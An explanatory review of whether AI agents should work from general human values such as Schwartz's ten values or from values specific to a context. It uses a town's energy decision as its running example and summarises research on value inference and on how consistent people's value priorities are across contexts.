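# General and context-specific human values as targets for AI agents

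## What values are, and what makes them general or context-specific

Values are the abstract ideals, such as security, freedom or the protection of nature, that people use to judge what matters and choose what to do. An AI agent that acts for people, or gathers their views for someone else to act on, needs a list of values. Psychologists, political scientists and designers have drawn up general lists, meant to cover all people in all circumstances. Some computer scientists have begun to draw up lists for a single context instead, such as a country's response to a pandemic or a town's energy policy.

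An agent might be asked to find out what a town's residents care about while the council decides how the town should get its electricity. The agent could ask them to weigh security against self-direction, two of the ten general values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's model. It could also ask them to weigh landscape preservation against energy independence. Answers about security would be useful again when the council turns to policing or schools, but the council couldn't tell from them which energy plan a resident prefers. A resident who puts security first might want local wind power because it makes the town less dependent on imported gas, or might want to keep the old gas plant because it has never failed. Answers about landscape and independence would bear directly on the energy plans but would be nearly worthless for decisions about schools.

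### Values, preferences, attitudes and norms

A person's *value priorities* are the order or weights they give to competing values. Computer scientists often call these "value preferences" or a "value system". A *value model* is a list of values together with an account of how they relate to one another. *Context* is the situation in which someone makes a decision, including the decision's subject, place and time, and the people concerned.

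Values are easily confused with preferences, attitudes and norms. Suppose a resident votes against putting wind turbines on the ridge above her town. She would rather have solar panels on the warehouse roofs, which is a preference because it compares two options. She dislikes wind turbines, which is an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing. People in the town expect one another not to build on the ridge, which is a norm, a rule of conduct to which others hold her. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* also distinguishes values from norms, describing values as motives from within and norms as motives from outside.

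The same 2026 paper treats values and norms as complements that together support considerate behaviour, so the resident may well act on both at once. An agent cannot tell from her vote alone which value is behind it. The value might be the protection of nature, tradition if her family has farmed below the ridge for generations, or wealth if she is thinking of the price of her house.

### Schwartz's ten values

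Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defined values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve people as guiding principles. He derived ten values from three things every human group has to manage: the needs of individuals as organisms, coordination between people, and the survival and welfare of the group. Conformity, for example, comes from the last two, since people must restrain harmful impulses to interact smoothly. Schwartz's is the most common general model in research. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a scoping review, counted 34 articles that used it and ten that used moral foundations theory, one of its rivals.

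The table lists the ten values in their order around Schwartz's circle, with the narrower values that he and his colleagues later divided them into.

| Value | Its goal | Broad group | Narrower values in the 2012 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting for oneself | Openness to change | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | Openness to change | Undivided |
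| Hedonism | One's own pleasure | Between openness to change and self-enhancement | Undivided |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement | Undivided |
| Power | Status, and control of people and resources | Self-enhancement | Dominance; resources; face (public image) |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | Conservation | Personal; societal |
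| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social expectations | Conservation | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often | Self-transcendence | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence | Concern; nature; tolerance |

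Nobody can prove that a list of values is complete, but Schwartz reported one check of his list of ten. Researchers in 18 countries added items to his survey for local values they thought it might lack. The new items correlated as expected with the ten values, and no eleventh value emerged.

Schwartz's model arranges the listed values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposite each other. An act that serves one value usually affects others. Someone who pursues personal success will often gain power and will often have less time for people who need help, so achievement sits beside power and across from benevolence. These oppositions are summarized by two dimensions, one contrasting self-enhancement (one's own interests) with self-transcendence (the welfare of others), and the other contrasting openness to change with conservation. Schwartz reported evidence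 for this structure in samples from 67 nations, though people in those samples differed a good deal in their priorities. The claim of universality applies to which values conflict and which are compatible, not to how people rank them.

A laboratory game illustrates why the oppositions between values matter. Schwartz had students divide money between themselves and an unknown member of their group. The cooperative choice cost the chooser a little and gave the other person the maximum. Among students who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated. Among those with each of the other three combinations of ratings, including students who rated both values high, 35% to 43% did. There were only 90 students, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but an agent that knew only how students rated benevolence would have predicted their choices badly.

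Schwartz compared his circle of values to the continuum of colours and called its division into ten arbitrary. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided it into 19 values and tested the result on 6,059 people in ten countries, about two thirds of them university students. The analyses supported the distinctions among the 19 values and, for the most part, their predicted order. Finer distinctions can help predict people's beliefs. In a study they cite from Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for one's own safety did not.

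However, a narrower value is still general. Universalism–nature, the preservation of the natural environment, applies to fishing and packaging as much as to wind farms. Dividing Schwartz's circle further would not by itself produce a context-specific value such as landscape preservation in energy policy.

### What "across situations" means

Even in the general model, context affects which values come into play. Schwartz (2022) wrote in *Understanding values* that values influence action when they are relevant in the context and important to the person. A job offer may bring achievement to mind, for example, while a car accident may bring security to mind. Values transcend situations only in the sense that the goal each value names stays the same.

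Studies have found exceptions to that constancy of meaning. Schwartz and his colleagues had counted being healthy as part of security, but in 45% of 255 samples the health item lay far from security on the statistical map. They concluded that its meaning may vary considerably across cultures. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports that attempts to validate the theory in China have so far produced inconsistent results. This is a practical difficulty for an agent, because two residents can give the same rating to the same word and mean different things by it.

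### How the questionnaires measure priorities

The older of Schwartz's two main instruments, the Schwartz Value Survey, lists 56 or 57 items, each with a short explanation, such as "equality (equal opportunity for all)". Respondents rate each item as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The later Portrait Values Questionnaire describes 40 people by what matters to them, for instance someone who likes to do things in an original way, and respondents rate how much each person is like them. Schwartz designed it for children from the age of 11, the elderly and people whose schooling had not trained them in abstract, context-free thinking. The European Social Survey, a regular survey of national populations, uses a version with 21 portraits.

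Raw ratings are a poor guide to priorities, since some people rate everything high. Researchers therefore subtract each person's own average:

priority of value *v* = mean rating of the items for *v* − mean rating of all items

A person's priority for a value can be scored by subtracting their average rating over the whole questionnaire from their rating of that value. If one resident rates security 6 and averages 5.5, while another rates it 4 and averages 3, their scores for security are +0.5 and +1, so the second resident gives it higher priority despite rating it lower. Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, defend this correction by arguing that values guide behaviour through their importance relative to a person's other values. The scores therefore depend on which values the questionnaire includes, because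 adding or removing one can shift the average.

Neither questionnaire mentions energy, or any other subject of decision. They ask about a person's life as a whole.

### A test of the circle

Most of the evidence for the circle comes from correlations among such ratings, which show which values people tend to find important together. *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies, with 1,086 participants in the United Kingdom and Brazil, that tested whether people also understand the values in that arrangement. In one study, 109 psychology students judged the similarity of 16 values, pair by pair, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers turned the average judgements into a map with similar values close together, then rotated and resized it to see how well it fit the map that Schwartz's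 model predicts. The fit was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. When other participants compared the ten values themselves, with definitions supplied, the fit was 0.89 in the British sample and 0.92 in the Brazilian one.

Other tasks gave weaker results. When participants sorted all 57 survey items into piles they chose themselves, the fit was only 0.49. Their map had one main dimension, running from personal to social values. The researchers suspect that the task partly explains the poor fit, because some people make a few large piles and lose the finer distinctions. In the last study, 152 people arranged the 57 items on a screen. Their average map fitted fairly well, at 0.71, but only 90 of them (59%) produced individual maps that matched the model significantly. People with more education were more likely to do so. The circle is therefore a reasonable first guess about how a population understands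 values, but it is much less reliable for the individual resident an agent is asking.

### Values that belong to one context

In 2022 the computer scientist Enrico Liscio and his colleagues defined a context-specific value as one that is both applicable and defined within a particular context. Their example is privacy on social media. Privacy is applicable when people share information online, while physical health probably is not, though it would be if the subject were the effects of using computers. Privacy can mean freedom from intrusion on one's solitude, or control over information about oneself. The second meaning fits social media, where privacy is a person's ability to control how far others collect, process and spread that information.

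An agent could satisfy one part of the definition without the other. If it took Schwartz's ten values and removed those unrelated to electricity, it would have a shorter list of general values, and security would still mean what it means everywhere else. To obtain a context-specific value, the agent would also have to say what security means in this decision, perhaps that the town can keep its lights on when foreign suppliers cut their exports. "Energy independence" is a better name for that value. Liscio and his colleagues proposed a method called Axies for identifying context-specific values, in which people use software to help them label written opinions with the values those opinions express.

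This conflicts somewhat with Schwartz's account, in which values differ from attitudes and norms because they apply across situations. By that standard, landscape preservation in energy policy may not be a value. But it is broader than an attitude to turbines, since it also applies to pylons, dams and solar fields. People can use it to judge plans that nobody has yet drawn up, and they can rank it against other values. It has most of the features that Schwartz attributes to values, except that it need not apply outside energy policy. Political scientists similarly distinguish basic from domain-specific values, and they disagree about whether the domain-specific ones are needed. *A Unified Theory of Value Based Reasoning and Public Opinion* argues that two basic values suffice to explain people's positions across policy areas.

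An agent cannot score a plan from a value alone, even a context-specific one. It also needs a *grounding*, a rule or measurement for determining how far an option promotes the value in the given context. For landscape preservation, this might be the number of homes from which a turbine is visible, and for energy independence, the share of electricity that the town produces itself. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) notes that researchers often overlook grounding.

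### The list, the ranking and what an agent ought to do

Discussions of AI and human values often confuse three questions: which values there are, how people rank them, and which ones an agent should follow. Evidence that answers one question may not help answer the others.

Computer scientists call drawing up the list of values *value identification* and finding each person's priorities *value system estimation*. Both are part of *value inference*, which means finding out which values matter in a context and how people prioritise them. Ranking the values on the list does not reveal mistakes in the list itself. If the agent never offers landscape preservation to the residents, their answers will not reflect it, and the agent may conclude that they do not care about it. People's priorities can also change while the list stays the same. A person who usually puts freedom above safety may put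 safety first during a pandemic, and both values can keep their meanings.

Researchers disagree about how far such reversals go. Schwartz describes priorities as an ordered system that characterises a person. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, by Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, holds that priorities also depend on the context of the decision and the person's social and cultural surroundings. Liscio's doctoral thesis, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, goes further and proposes that people construct their value preferences when they make the decision. If he is right, a questionnaire from last spring may record priorities that a resident will not apply when voting on the ridge.

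What the agent ought to do is a moral and political question, and neither surveying people's priorities nor combining them can settle it. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) treats combining priorities as a further step in value inference and seeks several agreements, each for a different group, where other methods produce a single one for everybody. But a procedure for reaching agreement does not show that the agreement is fair to those outside it. For example, nine in ten residents might put energy independence first, while the tenth might live under the turbines. In Schwartz's data from more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, those who gave high priority to conformity and tradition were less likely to agree that gay people should be free to live as they wish. An agent could use that correlation to predict opinion in a town where such priorities prevail,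 but it would still have no reason to help anyone restrict the lives of the town's gay residents.

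## The arguments for general values and for context-specific values

If a town's residents want to restrict the lives of their gay neighbours, a list of values compiled from the residents' opinions will include the values behind that wish and may include none that count against it. In that case, an agent that takes its values only from the context has no basis for objecting to the restrictions. This is one of the best reasons for wanting values that hold outside the context.

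The problem is harder to notice when people have stopped asking for something. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's point that preferences adapt to what is available. Tenants who have never had a say over their heating may not mention control when the council consults them about energy. An agent working from their comments would leave control off its list of values, whereas an agent that started with self-direction would at least ask about it.

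The other reasons for general values are more practical. With general values, the agent does not have to draw up a new list and question the residents again each time the council changes subject. General values also make it possible to compare towns. If one town's agent asks about landscape and another's asks about flooding, nobody can tell from the answers which town cares more about nature. The European Social Survey can compare countries because respondents everywhere rate the same portraits.

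A general model also comes with research on how its values relate to each other. If an agent using Schwartz's circle learns that a resident puts security first, it has some reason to expect, before asking, that novelty matters less to her. A new list of values written for a single decision has no such research behind it.

### Why so much of the research rests on Schwartz

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*) reviews research on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. McKinlay and colleagues analysed the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 172 papers and read 85 in full. Most of the papers took their understanding of values from Schwartz. A minority drew on Milton Rokeach, who classified values before Schwartz, or on moral foundations theory.

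The reviewers explain this by noting that Schwartz's theory has good empirical support and a structure well suited to implementation in a machine. A programmer can represent a person's priorities as ten numbers and take the relations between them from Schwartz's circle of values. But the reviewers also warn that researchers have hardly explored the alternatives, and they advise designers to ask whether Schwartz's model suits the purpose of their system.

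The reviewers offer these two reasons as their own explanation, without saying how many papers relied on Schwartz or what reasons those papers gave. One person coded all the papers, and the search ended in November 2023, so the review misses most of the recent work on language models. Neither reason shows that Schwartz's values help an agent choose well. The empirical support mostly concerns how people's priorities relate to one another, and ease of implementation benefits the programmer.

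In another part of the field, papers that don't use Schwartz's list of values usually use no list at all. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers in which values were a central concern, selected from 576 that cite any of four much-cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback. By its count, 79% of the 94 neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not say which group of people's values they meant. The review in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* included only papers that tried to define value alignment, so a theory of values was probably more common in its sample.

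Some figures from the second study are more reliable than others. Two people annotated each paper, and they agreed 86% of the time on whether it treated values as preferences or as principles. They agreed only 53% of the time on whether its account of values was "thin" (abstract and calculating) or "thick" (rooted in a society), so the finding that two thirds of the accounts were thin deserves little weight.

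Smart and colleagues also object to Schwartz's theory itself. They reject a fixed set of universal values and propose treating values as highly variable, with each instance tied to particular cultural circumstances. Schwartz's own data give this some support, since the health item's position on the map varied between samples. They also call the theory "ultimately monistic" because people resolve its conflicts by ranking values by importance. This objection is weaker, because they define monism as the view that a single value explains the worth of everything, and a person who ranks benevolence above power still has two values. The ranking does not reduce one to the other.

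### The case for context-specific values

An agent helping to decide what to build on a ridge has little use for hedonism as a value. Leaving it out saves the residents a question and avoids distorting their scores. Suppose a resident rates landscape preservation 6 and energy independence 5. Her average is 5.5, so after the usual correction, which subtracts her average from each rating, her priorities are +0.5 and −0.5. If the agent adds hedonism to the list and she rates it 1 because she sees no connection with electricity, her average falls to 4 and the two scores become +2 and +1. Energy independence has moved from below her average to above it, though her opinion of it has not changed. The two values keep their order, but a comparison of her scores with a neighbour's might change.

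More important, a context-specific value has a usable meaning. Philosophers distinguish thin evaluative concepts, such as goodness, from thick ones, such as health or beauty, which combine description with praise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count preference as a thin concept because it records that one option ranks above another but not why. Thick concepts are more informative but take more work to apply. They point out that judging whether an action was helpful requires estimating what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought it closer. Applying "security" to an energy plan takes similar work, much of which residents can skip if the value is given a name like "energy independence."

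A list of general values can also hide important conflicts. Some residents oppose the turbines to protect the ridge, and others support them to reduce carbon emissions. Both groups might rate universalism–nature as their highest value. A survey of general values would then show that they agree, and it would not help the council understand their dispute.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a plan must force a choice between two values because they are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. The circle describes which priorities tend to go together in people, not the effects of particular plans. McKinlay and colleagues give security and self-direction as an example of values that are inherently opposed in Schwartz's model, yet a town-owned wind farm might promote both.

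Finally, people may be able to answer questions about context-specific values when they cannot answer more general ones. McKinlay and colleagues report that earlier literature has observed people struggling to express their values outside concrete examples. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a reason. In fairly narrow decisions, people are often willing to weigh different values on a common scale. For example, they trade quality against cost when buying groceries, and time against comfort when planning a journey. It is much harder to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. A person might reasonably have no answer to that, and the general question "Do you value security more than freedom?" is more like this choice than like the choice of groceries.

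However, their claim covers only contexts without sharp practical or moral dilemmas. A resident can probably say how much more she would pay for electricity to keep the view. A farmer who would have to leave his land to make way for the turbines may find that no sum is comparable with what he would lose, even though the question is just as specific. Narrowing the context makes people more likely to be able to state a preference, but doesn't guarantee that they can.

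The arguments so far assume that the agent already has a list of values. Design researchers have long argued about where such a list should come from. In value-sensitive design, designers consider human values from the start of a project, and they have often worked with a prepared set of values such as privacy and autonomy. Critics argue that a designer who starts this way will sort whatever people tell her into the prepared set, overlook what does not fit, and tend to confirm the importance of values that other experts chose. These critics would first study what matters to people in their daily lives and name the values afterwards.

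In the town, an agent using Schwartz's list might classify a resident's remark about her grandfather's orchard as tradition. It might never learn that she meets her neighbours there, and that a plan that saved the trees but fenced them off would be no use to her.

This objection also applies to ready-made context-specific lists. A list of energy values taken from another town could mislead the agent in the same way, perhaps more so, because its wording would seem to fit. Investigators also need some initial ideas to decide whom to visit and what to ask about, and a general list could help them notice, for example, that they have spoken only to homeowners.

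### Standards tied to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that each AI system should meet the normative standards appropriate to its role. Their argument starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to score new answers, and the language model is trained to score well. The people comparing answers typically judge how good each one is as a response of a certain kind, for example by deciding which follows the instructions better. Similarly, a judge at a dog show may give first prize to a dog she would not want to own. This judgment is narrower than a preference, although researchers usually describe the method as aligning the system with people's preferences.

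Such judgements can guide a system adequately in the context they came from. The paper argues that they are unlikely to carry over to other contexts, and that a developer probably can't solve this by switching to a different set of weights for each context. Switching may be enough for a system with limited capabilities, but it only solves several narrow problems and combines the answers. An assistant that helps someone with many kinds of tasks over years needs something that stays the same across them.

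Their candidate is the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant remains uncertain about what a person wants and does not assume that a preference from one context holds in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It lets the person's values change without manipulating them. It also considers other people and might refuse a request to harm them.

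Role standards have features of both general and context-specific values. A role is a kind of context, but the same agent can be an assistant in the debate about energy and in the debate about schools, and its duty not to mislead the residents applies in both. That duty doesn't determine what the residents care about on the ridge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant would still have to learn what each user prefers, as well as how to assist. Role standards therefore provide some of the consistency people hope to get from general values, but they don't settle which list of values the agent should use to understand the town.

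Context-specific values work less well as a standard for criticising a bad context. Some roles are themselves objectionable, and an agent employed to find reasons for evicting tenants might meet every standard its employer recognises for the job. The paper's answer is that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on its standards, though not by simple majority. If most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, it argues, a system trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm. It suggests relying more on the people the harm would affect most, or in some cases giving one group a veto. These suggestions seem good, but the reasons for them (that people deserve equal respect, for instance, or that the worst-off have a special claim) come from general morality rather than from the role of assistant.

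### General values interpreted in each context

Many researchers prefer to combine the two kinds of value. In this layered view, an agent keeps a short list of general values and interprets them anew in each context. McKinlay and colleagues use the term "contextualisation" for the step in which the agent or its designer turns an abstract value into something that can guide action, such as a goal, a norm or a measurable feature of the environment. A care robot might have to act on different values with a patient than with a nurse or a relative, and might have to switch between them as it moves from room to room. Whole societies also change how they interpret values over centuries. Men once fought duels when someone threatened their honour, and many countries now forbid duelling, although people still understand honour as a value.

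The layered view is attractive, and researchers have built formal models of it. An agent could explain that energy independence matters to a town because it protects the town's security, and could compare the town with others on security. It could also check a draft list of local values against the general list to see whether it had missed anything.

But two residents who both put security first may still disagree, one wanting local wind power and the other the old gas plant. The layered agent has identified the right general value, but that value doesn't determine which plan to recommend. The agent will favor wind if it measures security by the share of electricity the town produces itself, and the gas plant if it measures security by the number of hours without power over the past thirty years. Whoever chooses the measure therefore settles the residents' disagreement about what matters,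 which has become a disagreement about what "security" means here.

McKinlay and colleagues warn that published AI guidelines tend to describe values vaguely, so developers have to interpret them, and different developers may do so inconsistently. Contexts are also too varied for developers to work out every interpretation beforehand. The agent would then have to do some of the interpreting while it is in use, when people have less opportunity to object.

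The example of honour raises another difficulty. If duelling once expressed honour and peaceful conduct expresses it now, something must make these two interpretations of one value. If a society may count anything as honourable, the general value constrains nothing, and the layered view becomes a set of context-specific lists with matching labels. If there are limits, for instance that no interpretation of a town's security may leave some households without heat, somebody has to state and defend those limits, which will provide much of the guidance that people expected from the general value.

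A context-specific value may also not belong under a single general value. Some residents may want to preserve the landscape for nature's sake, and others out of tradition. If the agent always classes landscape preservation under universalism–nature, it will draw the wrong conclusion about the traditionalists when the council proposes to close the old village school.

In a model of human decisions that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch, context instead affects how a person combines her evaluations of the options. She first evaluates the options separately by each relevant value, then combines these evaluations if she can, and then decides. Some options may remain unranked. Two residents might thus agree about what each plan does for landscape and for independence, yet weigh the two differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer this as a description of people, and do not claim that an agent built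 to the same design would make good decisions.

The layered view therefore shifts most of the dispute to how the values are interpreted. This can still be an improvement, because people can challenge an interpretation that has been written down. McKinlay and colleagues consider an agent whose only value is to satisfy its stakeholders, the people with an interest in what it does, and find it flexible but unpredictable. They think it is safer to build in well-defined values and a method for interpreting them, partly because others can audit the result. An auditor could at least ask why the agent had counted power cuts and ignored imports.

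### From what people value to what an agent should do

Whichever list it uses, an agent that has discovered what residents value has discovered a fact about them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that no such fact can show by itself what an agent ought to do. He separates the technical problem of getting values into a system from the normative problem of deciding which values to put there. Some researchers hope to avoid the normative problem by having the system learn from examples. The system might imitate a moral expert, infer values from the behaviour of many people, or emerge from a simulated evolution that selects the agents that behave most morally.

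Gabriel replies that each approach still requires a normative judgement. Someone has to decide who the moral expert is, whose behaviour should count and whether to exclude people who are manifestly unethical, or what criteria make one simulated agent more moral than another. These examples reflect the philosophical distinction between facts and values. We cannot work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, because they could be mistaken.

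The argument applies to Schwartz's samples from 67 nations as much as to comments at a town meeting, and it weakens this section's opening case for general values. Schwartz's list describes what motivates people. It includes power, conformity and tradition, and residents who wanted to restrict their gay neighbours' lives could appeal to the last two. An agent needs a moral standard, such as equal rights, to criticise those residents. Such a standard is general in that it applies to everyone, including those who reject it, whereas Schwartz's values are general in that people nearly everywhere recognise them as motives. An argument for moral principles that hold in every context therefore does not by itself support measuring security and tradition with a questionnaire.

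The residents' values are still relevant. Gabriel allows that there may be good reasons for training AI to understand human values better, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat people's reported preferences as information about what we care about. If the council accepts that it should give every resident's concerns equal weight, finding out what those concerns are will help it decide. But the principle of equal weight is a moral premise that the council could not have got from a survey.

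Gabriel wants AI researchers to look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection as fair. He does not think researchers have to find the true moral theory first. A defender of value lists can reply that the search for fair principles still needs a vocabulary of values, because an agent cannot give everyone's concerns equal weight in practice until it can name them. To ask whether a plan is fair to the household beneath the turbines, for example, someone has to say what the household could lose, such as quiet, the view or part of the house's price.

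The reply is right, but it doesn't support one kind of list over the other, because a fair decision about the ridge requires both general words like "equal" and local ones like "turbine noise". How the agent records values also matters. Gabriel doubts that engineers can build the technology now and load whatever values they like later. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a numerical reward, which suits moral theories that tell us to maximise good outcomes. It is harder to reconcile with rights, which rule out some actions however much good they would do. If the town's agent records every concern as a weight, a large enough saving on electricity will outweigh anything, including a family's claim not to be driven from its home. The agent may need to treat such a claim as a limit on the permissible plans, whether the list is general or local.

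### What would count in favour of each view

The case for general values would be stronger if a resident's priorities, measured once on a list like Schwartz's, predicted her choices about energy, policing and schools roughly as well as questions written for each subject did. That would require priorities to be fairly stable across contexts. The case would also be stronger if people working separately interpreted the same value similarly for the same town. An agent could then rely on a word like "security" with little further explanation. If one person measured security by power cuts and another by imports, the agent would learn little from the word alone.

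The case for context-specific values would be stronger if residents with the same general priorities often disagreed about plans, and their answers about landscape and independence predicted which side they took. It would also be stronger if people labelling the same opinions agreed more often when they used a local list than a general one, or if a local list regularly revealed concerns that users of a general list had missed. Much depends on how widely a local list can be used. The work of drawing one up for a single ridge is harder to justify if the next town has to start again than if the list works for most decisions about energy.

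It would also be worth checking whether people who lose out from a decision can find their complaint on the list of values the agent used. Local lists might predict votes very well but keep leaving out the concerns of tenants and others who seldom speak at meetings. If a general list included those concerns, that would be a reason to keep using it even where the local list predicted votes better.

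## Questionnaire studies of whether priorities hold across contexts

General values save an agent work only if a resident's priorities, measured once, carry over to other contexts. Psychologists have tested this by asking the same people about the same values in several contexts. Whether their results favour general values depends considerably on what must stay the same across contexts.

### Three kinds of consistency

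In *One and Not the Same*, Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012) distinguish three kinds of consistency. *Differential* consistency means that people keep their standing relative to others across contexts. For example, a pupil who values politeness more than her classmates do at home also values it more than they do at school, even if they all value it less at school. *Absolute* consistency means that a value is equally important in both contexts, which researchers usually check by comparing group averages. *Ipsative* consistency means that each person's values keep their order of importance.

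These can come apart completely. Suppose three pupils rate two values from 1 to 6, first as family members and then as students.

| Pupil | Achievement at home | Benevolence at home | Achievement at school | Benevolence at school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Cleo | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Cleo rates achievement highest of the three in both contexts and Ada rates it lowest, so the correlation between the home and school ratings is 1, the maximum. The same holds for benevolence. Yet from home to school, the average rating rises from 2 to 5 for achievement and falls from 5 to 2 for benevolence, and all three pupils put benevolence first at home and achievement first at school. An agent that used Cleo's home ratings to advise her about her studies would wrongly rank benevolence above achievement.

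The correlation across contexts can also be low when everyone's first value stays the same. Suppose three pupils all rate benevolence 5 in both contexts, and rate achievement 1, 2 and 3 at home and 3, 2 and 1 at school. The correlation for achievement is −1, but its average is still 2 and every pupil still puts benevolence first. An agent therefore cannot use a correlation across contexts, high or low, to determine whether anyone's first value has changed.

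### Adolescents in Israel and Germany

Daniel and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to measure differential consistency in values. They surveyed 2,350 pupils, aged about 11 or about 16, from the majority populations of Israel and Germany. They excluded pupils who had rated every item the same in at least one context, which left 2,008. To avoid tiring the pupils, they asked about only four of Schwartz's ten values, one from each side of his circle. They used three items for each value, such as "curious", "creative" and "freedom" for self-direction. Each pupil rated the same 12 items as a family member, as a student and as an Israeli or a German. The researchers then made the usual correction by subtracting the pupil's average rating in each context from the ratings in that context.

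The table gives the correlations between contexts.

| Value | Israelis: family and school | Israelis: family and country | Israelis: school and country | Germans: family and school | Germans: family and country | Germans: school and country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Achievement | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Conformity | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
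| Benevolence | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The correlations are all positive and average about 0.42 among the Israelis and 0.53 among the Germans. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that a pupil who is above average on a value in one context has a two-in-three chance of being above average on it in another, compared with one in two if the scores were unrelated. For the lowest correlation in the table, between Israeli pupils' benevolence at home and at school, the chance is only about 57%.

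Some of the remaining difference between contexts is noise. In a pilot study, 48 adolescents answered the questionnaire twice, 24 days apart, and their answers for the same context correlated at only 0.49, about as low as the correlations between different contexts. Daniel and colleagues argue that context still matters, because the pupils answered for all the contexts in one sitting, could remember their earlier answers, and still chose to answer differently. They also cite an earlier study in which people's scores on Schwartz's values correlated at between 0.66 and 0.88 over two weeks. That is a fair reply, but the earlier study used a different instrument, and three-item scales are imprecise. Their average reliability (a measure of how well the items for one value agree with one another) was 0.65. The standard correction for unreliability, which here means dividing by 0.65, would raise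 the average correlations between contexts to roughly 0.65 for the Israelis and 0.81 for the Germans. The pupils' relative standing therefore probably held up better across contexts than the table suggests, although the correction is rough and answering everything in one sitting may have made them look more consistent than they are.

The averages were less consistent across contexts. In earlier work by Daniel and Knafo, people rated achievement high and benevolence low as students, but as family members they rated benevolence, conformity and tradition high and self-direction low. Cleo's reversal is therefore exaggerated, but its direction is realistic. The 2012 paper does not examine averages or how each pupil ranked their values, and its correlations cannot show how many of the 2,008 pupils put a different value first in different contexts.

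Daniel and colleagues then repeated the survey with 2,016 adolescents from minorities: immigrants from the former Soviet Union in both countries, Arab citizens of Israel, and Turkish immigrants in Germany. Many of the immigrants were second-generation. The correlations between family, school and country were again all positive, from 0.14 to 0.63. These pupils also rated the values as members of their ethnic group. In Israel, those ratings correlated positively with the ratings for the other contexts, from 0.19 to 0.48. In Germany, both minorities showed negative correlations for self-direction and conformity, from −0.23 to −0.41. For example, Turkish pupils who valued conformity more as members of their ethnic group tended to value it less in the family, at school and as Germans. Benevolence in the ethnic context was almost unrelated to benevolence elsewhere. Achievement in the ethnic context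 correlated positively with achievement elsewhere among the Turkish pupils, but hardly at all among those from the former Soviet Union.

The researchers, who had not expected this result, suggest that these adolescents experience conforming to their ethnic culture as an act of independence from everyone else. This fits a statistical map of the ratings, where conformity in the ethnic context lay next to self-direction in the other three contexts, although the two values are opposed in Schwartz's circle. The Turkish pupils answered in German while the Arab pupils answered in Arabic, which might have sharpened the conflict for the Turkish pupils. But the immigrants from the former Soviet Union answered mostly in the majority language in both countries, and their results also differed between the countries. Other possible explanations include German policy towards immigrants and a wider gap between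 the cultures, but the study's data cannot distinguish between them.

An agent that used a pupil's standing in one context to predict it in another would do slightly better than chance for most of these adolescents. For the immigrants' children in Germany, it would do worse than chance on two of the four values whenever one of the contexts was the ethnic group. An overall figure for consistency would not show this, because these groups are a small part of the population.

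### Students with home and university in mind

Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire specifies no context, on the assumption that a respondent's priorities are the same in every context. *Revisiting the Trans-situationality of Values in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire* (De Wet et al., 2019) tested this assumption on students in sociology classes at two universities, 52 in Austria and 61 in South Africa. The students first answered the questionnaire as Schwartz wrote it, then with their family or home in mind. Two weeks later they answered it with the university in mind.

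De Wet and colleagues conclude that people have one universal set of values, and that the context they are thinking of "somewhat" influences how they prioritise them. This agrees with the results from Israel and Germany. Their study also comes closer to an AI agent's situation than those studies did, because it compares answers given without a context, as in a general survey, with answers given for a particular context.

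The order of the questionnaires complicates the comparison. The students answered for home straight after the version without a context, when they could still remember their answers, and for university two weeks later, when they probably could not. Differences between home and university may therefore reflect the passage of time as well as the context. The question format may also have changed. A conference talk, *Testing effects of question formats in Schwartz's Portrait Values Indicator* (2014), describes a two-wave study with exactly the same numbers of sociology students in the same two countries. In its second wave, the researchers split each portrait into two separate questions. If these were the same students, the new format could also explain some of the difference.

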